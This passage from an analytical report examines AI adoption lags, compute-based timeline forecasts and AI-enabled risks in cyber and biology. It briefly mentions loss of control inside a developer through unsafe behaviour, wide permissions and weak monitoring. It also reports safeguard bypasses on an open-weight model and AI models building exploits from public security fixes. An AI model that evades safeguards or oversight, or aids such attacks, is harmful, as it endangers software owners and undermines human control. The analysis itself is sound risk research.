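Medicine shows how long that wait might be. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study that the company published in *Science* in October 2026. Its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests until they reached a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The system might do less well in a real clinic, where patients can forget symptoms or refuse tests, but its lead is large.

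A hospital can't act on this result just by buying the system. The table compares the obstacles it would face with those a software company faces when adopting a coding agent.

| | Diagnosis in a hospital | Programming in a software company |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Regulators must clear the product, and the law reserves many decisions for licensed clinicians | The employer agrees |
| Mistakes | A patient may suffer harm, and it may be unclear whether the doctor, hospital or developer is liable | The team can often restore the previous version |
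| Records | Notes and test results sit in several systems, under privacy rules | The code and its history usually sit in one place |
| Payment | Insurers pay for visits and procedures, and may not pay for software | The company that buys the tool keeps the savings |
| Checking | The true diagnosis may take months to emerge | Automatic tests often take minutes |

The way healthcare providers are paid can discourage them from adopting AI. *Why AI is good for our health but may hurt our wallets* (2024) gives the example of software that listens to an appointment and writes the doctor's notes. The provider pays for a licence but receives no new revenue, because the software isn't direct medical care. A clinic paid by the visit could even lose money from a more accurate diagnosis if patients stop coming back.

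Building trust also takes work. AHRQ, the US government agency that researches health-care quality, advises hospitals to define what counts as an AI-related safety event, give staff a way to report one, and compare an AI product's actual performance with the vendor's claims. Hospitals also have to train clinicians. Even then, a correct diagnosis helps only if a surgeon or a hospital bed is available.

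These obstacles help explain why hospitals use few of the AI products that regulators have cleared. *The deployment has already happened* cites an audit by a research network at Stanford and Harvard, which counted more than 1,200 AI medical devices cleared in the United States. Hospitals routinely used fewer than 15% of them. Some of the rest may not be useful, so institutions may not be responsible for all of the low use.

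Doctors can adopt AI quickly when it bypasses these obstacles. Beger reports in *The Adoption Problem Is Solved* that 65% of American physicians took up a free AI tool for clinical decisions in under two years. They needed only their licence number, and no hospital had to buy anything. Note-writing software has also spread quickly despite the payment problem, perhaps because it saves doctors time typing. Both kinds of tool leave the decisions to the doctor. Changes that would let AI replace part of the doctor's work are slower, and most of the savings would come from that replacement.

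In software, the same company usually does the work, checks it and benefits from it. By Anthropic's figures, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. However, Anthropic builds Claude and is not a typical software company. Adoption will also be slower in some parts of software, because automatic tests miss many faults and code for a pacemaker or a bank's payment system needs outside approval, like the rest of the product.

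### Where the historical lag is a good guide

Past delays are most informative about uses of AI that require expensive rebuilding or the consent of many outside parties. They also matter more when errors take a long time to appear, or when whoever pays for the change receives little of the gain. Hospitals meet most of these conditions, and so do courts, schools and power grids. The old timescales are a poor guide to work that people already do on a computer, can check cheaply and can change without asking anyone else. Programming is the clearest example, and much of AI research, translation and routine data analysis is similar. (Someone who wants to misuse AI may also need nobody's consent, so the lag may offer little protection from harm.)

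A national economy contains both kinds of work, and fast adoption in a small part of it could still show up in the statistics. Suppose work resembling programming takes up 5% of all hours, and AI triples output per hour there within five years. That would free about 3.3% of the country's working hours. If people spent the freed time on equally valuable work, national output would grow by roughly an extra 0.7% a year. The boost would fade after five years unless slower industries had begun to catch up.

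Several measures would show whether they are catching up, including how many hours a week people use AI in jobs outside software, the market share of firms founded around AI, and how often organisations let AI act without a person's approval. The delay between a medical product's clearance and its routine use would be an especially good test of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis. If models keep improving at twice the old pace and that delay does not shrink, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about medicine. If it shrinks as models improve, capability can remove some of the barriers they describe as external, and forecasts based on steam or electricity will place AI's effects too late.

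## What can forecasts based on compute tell us?

Forecasts based on compute estimate how soon developers will have enough computation to build a given capability, whereas historical comparisons start from how long societies take to use a technology. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute the capability needs, projects how fast chips and efficiency will improve and spending will grow, and finds the year in which the available compute reaches the required amount. This gives a date for the capability itself, though readers often assume its consequences will arrive at the same time.

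### Working out a date

If a capability needs R times as much effective compute as today's best models have, and effective compute grows g-fold a year, the wait in years is

ln R / ln g

Suppose R is 10,000. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, g is 12 and the wait is 3.7 years. If efficiency instead grows sixfold, g is 24 and the wait falls to 2.9 years. If compute growth slows to 1.5-fold while efficiency still triples, g is 4.5 and the wait is 6.1 years. The table also gives the wait in years for other requirements.

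| Effective compute needed | Growth of 4.5× a year | Growth of 12× a year | Growth of 24× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times today's | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 times | 6.1 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 1 million times | 9.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 100 million times | 12.2 | 7.4 | 5.8 |

A severe slowdown in compute growth delays the forecast date of an AI capability by a few years. Assumptions about how much compute that capability requires usually move the date more, because forecasters know so little about the requirement. They can estimate past growth in compute, but nobody can measure how much compute it will take to train a model that does not exist yet.

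Compute is easier to forecast than capability. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, expected the largest training runs to use about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's by the late 2020s or early 2030s, and about a million times as much effective compute. Training costs were doubling every ten months at the time. Scharre assumed that this doubling time would lengthen as companies approached the limits of what they could spend, and used a figure of a month and a half per year, which the report called arbitrary. The projection has held up reasonably well so far. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released a little over two years after GPT-4, used about 24 times as much compute, which is slightly ahead of Scharre's starting trend. But the projection doesn't tell us what a model with a million times GPT-4's effective compute could do.

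### Biological anchors

The best-known attempt to estimate the requirement is *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted to know when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Since no such model existed, Cotra used the human brain and its evolution as reference points, or anchors.

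Cotra's lowest anchor was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, about 10^24 FLOP (roughly 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 30 years). The highest was the computation performed by all the nervous systems that evolved on the way to humans, about 10^41 FLOP. For most of the others, Cotra assumed a neural network that runs on about as much compute as a brain, and extrapolated from existing models how much compute it would take to train.

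Cotra weighted each anchor, projected hardware prices, spending and efficiency, and estimated a roughly even chance of affordable transformative AI by about 2050. The definition of transformative AI refers to economic change, but the calculation covers only training a sufficiently capable model, so Biological anchors is a forecast of capability.

The highest and lowest anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, which would take almost 16 years to cross even at 12-fold annual growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the comparison was uninformative because the compute a machine needs depends on its design, and evolution used computation in a completely different way. This is a strong objection to treating any one anchor as an estimate. The anchors are more useful for showing how wide the range of possible requirements was.

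Another input, the rate at which efficiency improves, now looks clearly wrong. Cotra assumed that efficiency would double every two to three years, which would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3 to 6 over five years. If efficiency triples every year, which is near the middle of later estimates, the factor is 243. In 2022 Cotra brought the median date forward to about 2040, partly because AI that could speed up AI research might be enough to produce the remaining advances.

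### Models with feedback

Tom Davidson built that feedback into a model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), also for Open Philanthropy. The model forecasts the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. Davidson guessed that full automation would take about 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods, and that the 20% level would take about 10,000 times less.

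That gap is the same as in the worked example, where crossing it took 3.7 years with constant growth of 12-fold a year. Davidson's central estimate was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than three months and a 20% chance of more than ten years. In the model, partial automation attracts investment and speeds up research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster and faster. "Readily" means that firms could profitably automate the work within about a year if they tried, which is an easier condition than most hospitals face.

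The feedback might stall if researchers run short of compute for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the recent acceleration at Anthropic rules out the strictest version of this view, because extra research labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress. But the shortage could still limit progress later. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than before, but has become only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating.

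Epoch AI's GATE, published in 2025 by Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, projects how compute affects economic growth. Investment buys compute, effective compute determines how many tasks AI can do, and an economic model calculates the effects on output, wages and further investment. The tasks that AI can't do limit output, but even before AI can do every task, growth in the model can far exceed anything in history, because the supply of AI workers expands as fast as people build chips.

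With GATE's default settings, it makes sense to invest trillions of dollars in AI immediately, far more than anyone was spending. Investors in the model know how valuable automation will be, and its basic version leaves out the time organisations take to learn to use AI. GATE is therefore better at showing how investment, automation and growth depend on one another than at predicting when growth will accelerate.

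### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its current model in December 2025. The model forecasts the automation of AI research, starting with an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. It forecasts little about the rest of the economy.

The model extrapolates from recent measurements instead of comparing AI with brains. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used three measurements: the length of task AI can complete, AI companies' revenue, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. They preferred uplift because it is easier to say what uplift an Automated Coder would bring than how long a task it could complete.

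A simplified calculation shows how the uplift method works. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast in August 2026, an uplift of 2. Kokotajlo also estimated that the gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. If the starting uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the date would move to about April 2030.

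The three forecasters' overall views in August differed more than this, even though they used the same model.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

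These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. They have also changed quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 that spring.

METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled then led to a larger revision of the forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even the fastest version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4%. All of the forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which could replace a company's whole human research staff, in 2027. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had written the update quickly and might have made modelling errors, and their new forecast depends heavily on METR's guess that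 AI caused most of the acceleration.

A simpler model gives a later date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model by Thomas Kwa with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa assumed that the automated share of AI research rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Kwa found that the date depends mainly on how quickly further efficiency gains become harder to find and how much extra effective compute it takes to automate more of the work.

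Uncertainty about how much compute automation requires can alone move a forecast by years. On Kwa's curve, going from 50% to 99% automation takes between about 1,000 and about 240 million times more effective compute, across the plausible range. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, that would take between 2.8 and 7.8 years. Kwa also found that changing one uncertain assumption in the AI Futures Model, about whether each doubling of task length comes faster than the last, could move its forecast date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

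| Forecast | What it forecasts | Main basis for the requirement | Central result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Capability | Brains and evolution | About 2050 |
| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | Automation of cognitive work | A guess of 10^36 FLOP | About 3 years from 20% to 100% |
| GATE (2025) | Economic growth | The user's choice of settings | Varies with the settings |
| Kwa's model (February 2026) | Automation of AI research | Share of research tasks automated so far | 99% in 2032 |
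| AI Futures forecast (November 2026) | Automation of AI research | Recent trends and METR's assessment | Full automation in 2027 |

### What would a compute slowdown do?

A model's time horizon, as METR defines it, is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. METR tests models on many tasks with known human completion times, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. In Epoch AI's data, the horizon rises from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to five minutes for GPT-4 and over two hours for GPT-5. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes an expert two hours.

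Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that the horizon's growth rate must be proportional to the growth rate of compute. They start from the effect of effective compute on the horizon:

growth in horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in efficiency)

Here each growth rate is measured on a logarithmic scale, and γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Next they assume that efficiency improves only through experiments, which need compute, and that new ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises. In the long run, efficiency then grows at a fixed multiple, m, of the growth in experimental compute. If companies divide their compute between training and experiments in steady proportions, the result is

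growth in horizon = γ × (1 + m) × growth in compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that γ is about 0.45 and cite a value of about 0.95 for m. With these values, the horizon doubles about every seven months if compute grows fourfold a year, which matches the trend from 2019 to 2025. If compute grows only twofold a year, its logarithmic growth rate halves, and the horizon takes almost 14 months to double.

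Under OpenAI's own spending plans, compute growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, the slowdown would delay AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and AI that completes them 80% of the time by seven years. The harder milestone is delayed longer because more of the progress towards it would have to happen after compute growth had slowed.

The forecast leaves out the possibility that AI systems that do research drive progress without more compute. Adding human researchers to the equations makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts the horizon's growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. AI researchers could matter far more, because their numbers and skill can grow much faster than those of a company's human staff. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this is already happening.

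### Do the two trends rise together for a reason?

Any two quantities that grow exponentially will look closely related on a chart. OpenAI's staff and revenue also grew while its models' time horizons lengthened, but that doesn't show that either one caused the longer horizons. Showing that more compute caused them requires other evidence.

Like Ho and colleagues, Whitfill and colleagues compared models built with the same methods but differing in size, using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95% after also adjusting for how well each model's size matched its training data. The relationship weakened somewhat for the largest models, and two families are a small sample. This is fairly good evidence that compute lengthens the horizon when methods stay the same, but it provides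 no evidence that more compute causes better methods, the part of the argument that accounts for almost 50% of the predicted growth.

Comparing models across years overstates the effect of compute. A LessWrong post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, plotted horizons against estimated training compute and found the relationship in its title. Whitfill and colleagues' γ implies that ten times the compute lengthens the horizon only 2.8-fold if methods don't change. Much of the difference probably comes from newer models having both more compute and better methods. The post acknowledges this problem and reports that the horizon correlated better with release date than with compute.

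Individual models can depart a long way from the trend.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 110 minutes |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 42 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 137 minutes |

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b used less than a quarter of GPT-4's compute and had a horizon eight times as long. GPT-5 used far less compute than Grok 4 but did slightly better. Whitfill and colleagues' argument is consistent with these results because it concerns a company's total research compute over many years. Their equation is therefore unsuitable for predicting a particular model's horizon from its training run.

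Capability growth sped up when compute growth did not, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed ratio between the two. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the best scores on its capabilities index between December 2021 and December 2025. Scores rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, about 90% faster. A forecast made in April 2024 by extending the first line would have been about 12 points too low by the end of 2025, about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

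The size and date of the acceleration are uncertain because the lines depend on only 17 record-setting models. The 90% confidence interval runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up, and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. Two lines fitted better than one in 90% of resampled datasets by one common test and in about 80% by another. Epoch AI did not test a smooth curve, so progress may have accelerated gradually. Growth in the time horizon sped up less, and about six months later.

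If the spread of reasoning models caused the acceleration and was a one-off improvement, capability growth could return to its old relationship with compute. But a forecaster can't tell from the compute trend when the next such improvement will come or how large it will be.

### The record so far

People who expected growth in compute to keep producing better models have predicted capability more accurately than those who expected progress to stall. For example, Ramani and Wang's doubts about further scaling soon proved wrong. Many forecasters who took scaling seriously still underestimated how much models would improve.

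*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits Cotra's January 2026 prediction that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Extending the long-run trend would have given just under 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released weeks later, already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about 5 for the previous record holder. The confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

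The record of *AI 2027* is more mixed. In this scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the estimate had risen to 70% to 90%. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The group was grading its own scenario, but it published the misses as well as the successes.

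A long time horizon is still a poor guide to how well a model does ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from capability scores with data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. Some of this gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete as written. If a quarter of the tasks were impossible, no model could succeed on 80% of them, however short they were.

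Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a smaller gap, with 50% horizons only two or three times shorter on typical tasks at AI companies than on METR's tests. But on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, horizons were about 20 times longer than on METR's tests. A forecaster who predicts when AI will reach a "one-month" horizon therefore has to specify the kind of task.

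METR has begun to test models on work that is harder to check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had models design new AI evaluations, among other tasks. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

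Forecasts of economic effects have more often been too early. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ many radiologists. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that AI agents might "materially change the output of companies" that year, but most executives surveyed around the end of the year still reported no effect on productivity. Both men inferred what organisations would do with AI directly from what it could soon do. They did not derive their dates from compute, but forecasters who do so make the same mistake if they assume that a capability has economic effects as soon as it arrives.

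*AI 2027* shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In the August grading, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put AI's measured help to software research much further behind the scenario than the other indicators. AI companies' revenue was not as far behind and has since overtaken the scenario.

### Adding a lag for impact

To predict when AI will have an economic effect, a forecaster should estimate a range for when AI will be able to do the work and another for how long organisations will then take to use it widely. Suppose AI will be able to do some job in 2, 4 or 8 years, and adoption will then take 1, 5 or 15 years, with every combination equally likely. The table shows how many years pass before the effect appears.

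| | Adoption takes 1 year | Adoption takes 5 years | Adoption takes 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability arrives in 2 years | 3 | 7 | 17 |
| Capability arrives in 4 years | 5 | 9 | 19 |
| Capability arrives in 8 years | 9 | 13 | 23 |

There is a two in three chance of having the capability within five years, but only a two in nine chance of seeing its effect by then. The adoption lag accounts for about 85% of the variance in the final date, so even a perfect forecast of compute and capability would leave most of the uncertainty about that date.

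The lag should differ by industry, for the reasons given in the last section. A forecaster might allow one to five years for programming and five to twenty for hospital diagnosis, and revise those ranges as evidence on use comes in. The capability date and the lag may also be linked. AI good enough to reorganise a company's records could shorten the lag, and firms that prepare while models are still too weak have less to do when a strong one arrives. In that case, the forecaster should pair early capability dates with shorter lags more often than the table does.

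We also can't infer the size of an effect from its date. The size depends on how much of the economy's work AI changes and how much it improves that work. Forecasters should publish separate predictions for when AI will gain a capability, how long the effect will take to follow, and how large it will be, so that an error in one prediction can't hide an error in another.

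## Which dangers grow with compute, and which wait for other inputs?

A hospital has to reorganise before AI makes it more productive, but an attacker can use AI to break into the hospital's computers as soon as a model is good enough to help. A developer could lose control of its own AI system even if no customer had ever used it. The slow payoff from steam, electricity and computers is good evidence of how long organisations take to change, but not of how soon a new capability can do harm.

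Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, measure the danger from deliberate misuse as expected harm:

expected harm a year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

AI can raise any of the three. A more capable model mainly raises the chance of success, while a cheap model that anyone can download may mainly raise the number of attempts. Anterola and colleagues also multiply the harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. This factor is 1 for ordinary public access through the developer's servers and lower for restricted access. It can be higher for open weights because users can remove the safeguards. Two models with the same training compute can therefore pose very different risks.

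For each kind of harm, the table shows how well training compute predicts the capability and what else has to be in place before the harm occurs.

| Harm | Does training compute predict the capability? | What else does the harm require? | Who has to adopt AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Loosely | Access to a model and a target with an unfixed flaw | The attacker |
| Biological attack by a novice with a chatbot | Probably for knowledge, unclear for laboratory success | Practical skill, materials and equipment | The attacker |
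| Misuse of a specialised biological model | Poorly | The right training data, expertise and a laboratory | A few specialists |
| Loss of control inside a developer | Partly, and total compute matters too | Unsafe behaviour, wide permissions and weak monitoring | The developer |
| Job loss | Partly | Employers or customers who replace people | Much of the economy |
| Concentration of power | Partly | Control of the best systems, and a state or market that relies on them | One government or many customers |

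### How well does compute predict hacking ability?

Few studies relate training compute directly to scores on dangerous tasks, partly because the leading developers keep their compute secret. A rough comparison for hacking suggests that capability has risen along with compute, but that recent gains have come with smaller increases in compute. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that the length of hacking tasks that models complete half the time has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so each doubling in task length went with roughly a 3.7-fold increase in compute over the whole period, but only a 2.1-fold increase recently.

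Inference compute matters here too. The best models in that study handled tasks that take human experts a little over three hours. When the researchers gave one of them, GPT-5.3 Codex, a budget of 10 million tokens for each task it had failed, the length of the tasks it could handle rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That gain equals about ten months of progress at the recent pace, with no change in the model's training compute.

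GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August 2026, shows how much a model's capability can depend on the later stages of training. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training. The model's score on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to find and exploit software flaws, more than doubled to 54.4%, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). Post-training also uses compute, so total compute rose, but a regulator who looked only at the pretraining run would have seen no difference between the two models.

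A model's dangers also depend on what its developer trains it to do. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai added new data and training environments to build a better programming agent. The company then delayed publishing the model's weights because of the cybersecurity risk. In July 2026, American and British government testers examined Kimi K3, another open-weight model. It did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its choosing on the target, in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 tasks on average.

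### One researcher and $100,000

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical way to prove that a message or website is genuine. It was designed to withstand future quantum computers, and the US standards agency, NIST, was considering it as a standard. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for about $100,000. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38 operations, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break.

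The researcher who supervised the project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice about managing the work. Many criminal groups could hire such a person and spend $100,000. They could not have obtained the model, though, because Anthropic had made it available only to selected defenders.

The attack also harmed nobody. HAWK was still experimental, as Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) notes, and Anthropic had told its designers about the weakness in June, the month before publishing it. The same discovery, made with the same capability, would have been far more serious a few years later if banks and governments had already built HAWK into their systems.

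People can take longer to check a result than an AI model took to find it. Mythos Preview needed about a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data. Two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that the attack was correct. This slows scientists more than criminals, because a criminal can test an attack by running it and does not need to understand why it works.

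### How fast dangerous ability spreads

An attacker does not have to train a model. *The Closing Window* notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few chips can run it. So for most attackers, the important date is when somebody releases a comparable model with open weights.

Open-weight models take about half a year to match the best closed models on cyber tasks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months before. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organizations use different tests, so the small difference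 between their estimates means little.

Developers of closed models can block harmful requests, but this protection largely disappears once the weights are public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's researchers met no refusals when they used GLM-5.3 to build attacks.

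The half-year is still useful. During that time, the defenders who had received Mythos Preview from Anthropic found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Whether this head start protects anyone depends on how quickly the software's owners install the fixes.

### Why slow adoption can favour attackers

When a software company publishes a security fix, it also reveals that its software had a flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to attack the Firefox web browser. Using only information that was public when each version came out, the model built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The whole project cost more than $100,000, including setting up a realistic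 test. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about as much on them.

Closed models can do this as well. Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes, and 8 full exploits from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Anthropic concludes that a lack of expertise, which used to slow attackers at this stage, has largely stopped doing so.

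A made-up example shows why the attackers' speed matters so much. Suppose that owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days. If attackers need 60 days to turn a published fix into an attack, 25% of the machines are still vulnerable when the attack is ready. If AI cuts that time to two days, 95% are still vulnerable. Doubling the owners' speed would lower that only to 91%. If the largest companies instead receive the fix in secret and protect 60% of the machines before publication, 38% are still vulnerable two days after it.

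Attackers have reorganised quickly around AI. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of the operation. Around the same time, the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

In July 2026 the makers of WordPress, a popular program for running websites, released an emergency fix for a flaw that let anyone take over a standard installation. Attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later (UT Austin, *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*, 2026), when few website owners could have read the announcement.

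Three months later, the flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, turned out less badly. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, explains that researchers had noticed several bugs in 2024, but the bugs stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif, with help from AI, worked out how to exploit them. PHP's maintainers and the researchers spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before publishing the fixes on 21 October.

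Attackers had begun even earlier, on 17 October, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. But on 23 October, Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, cited dozens of experts who said no attempt had succeeded and most published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. CrowdSec had seen attempts from 1,187 internet addresses by 25 October and reported no mass exploitation the next day (*PHP2Shell in the Wild*, 2026). GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted about 209,000 attempts by 28 October. Two succeeded, both by the same attacker against decoy servers that GreyNoise had deliberately left vulnerable.

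Whittaker credits the early, secret distribution of fixes and the difficulty of exploiting these particular bugs. That difficulty was luck. Many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and millions of sites and servers were still vulnerable at the end of October. The PHP Foundation, a charity that maintains the language, receives more and more bug reports but has about the same number of contributors as before.

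Failed attacks can also cause harm. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Japanese banks went offline while officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen no successful break-in. The expected-harm equation counts only successful attacks, so it would give a harm near zero for this episode.

Some defenders, including Firefox's maker Mozilla, are optimistic. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", because AI can help them find a program's flaws before attackers do, though they may have to put everything else aside to do it. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits Mozilla's progress both to better models and to the company's improved techniques for steering them and filtering their output. Mozilla could afford the complementary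 investment in those techniques, but a small charity or a town council with one technician may not be able to.

The odds favour the attacker at the point of entry and the defender afterwards. An attacker can try several ways in and needs only one to work. If a deceptive email succeeds 10% of the time and a software flaw 20%, an attacker who tries both gets in 28% of the time. Once inside, the attacker usually has to complete several steps in a row, and a defender who blocks any of them stops the attack. Ament and colleagues do not say which side open-weight models will help more overall. In the short run, though, a shortage of time and staff is mostly a problem for defenders.

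### Biology: knowledge and practical skill

Language models contain a great deal of biological knowledge. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI's o3 answered about 44% of questions correctly, while expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities. Models would already be very dangerous if this kind of knowledge were all that a novice lacked.

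A trial in a real laboratory suggests that novices need more than knowledge to carry out biology work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an experiment that the research organisation Active Site ran between June and August 2025. In the experiment, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of standard biology tasks, after being randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. About 5.2% of those with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without them.

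Those percentages are four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers estimated that, across all the tasks together, AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The result rules out a very large benefit for novices from the models of mid-2025. Models have improved a lot since then, and the trial did not test whether AI helps people who already have laboratory training.

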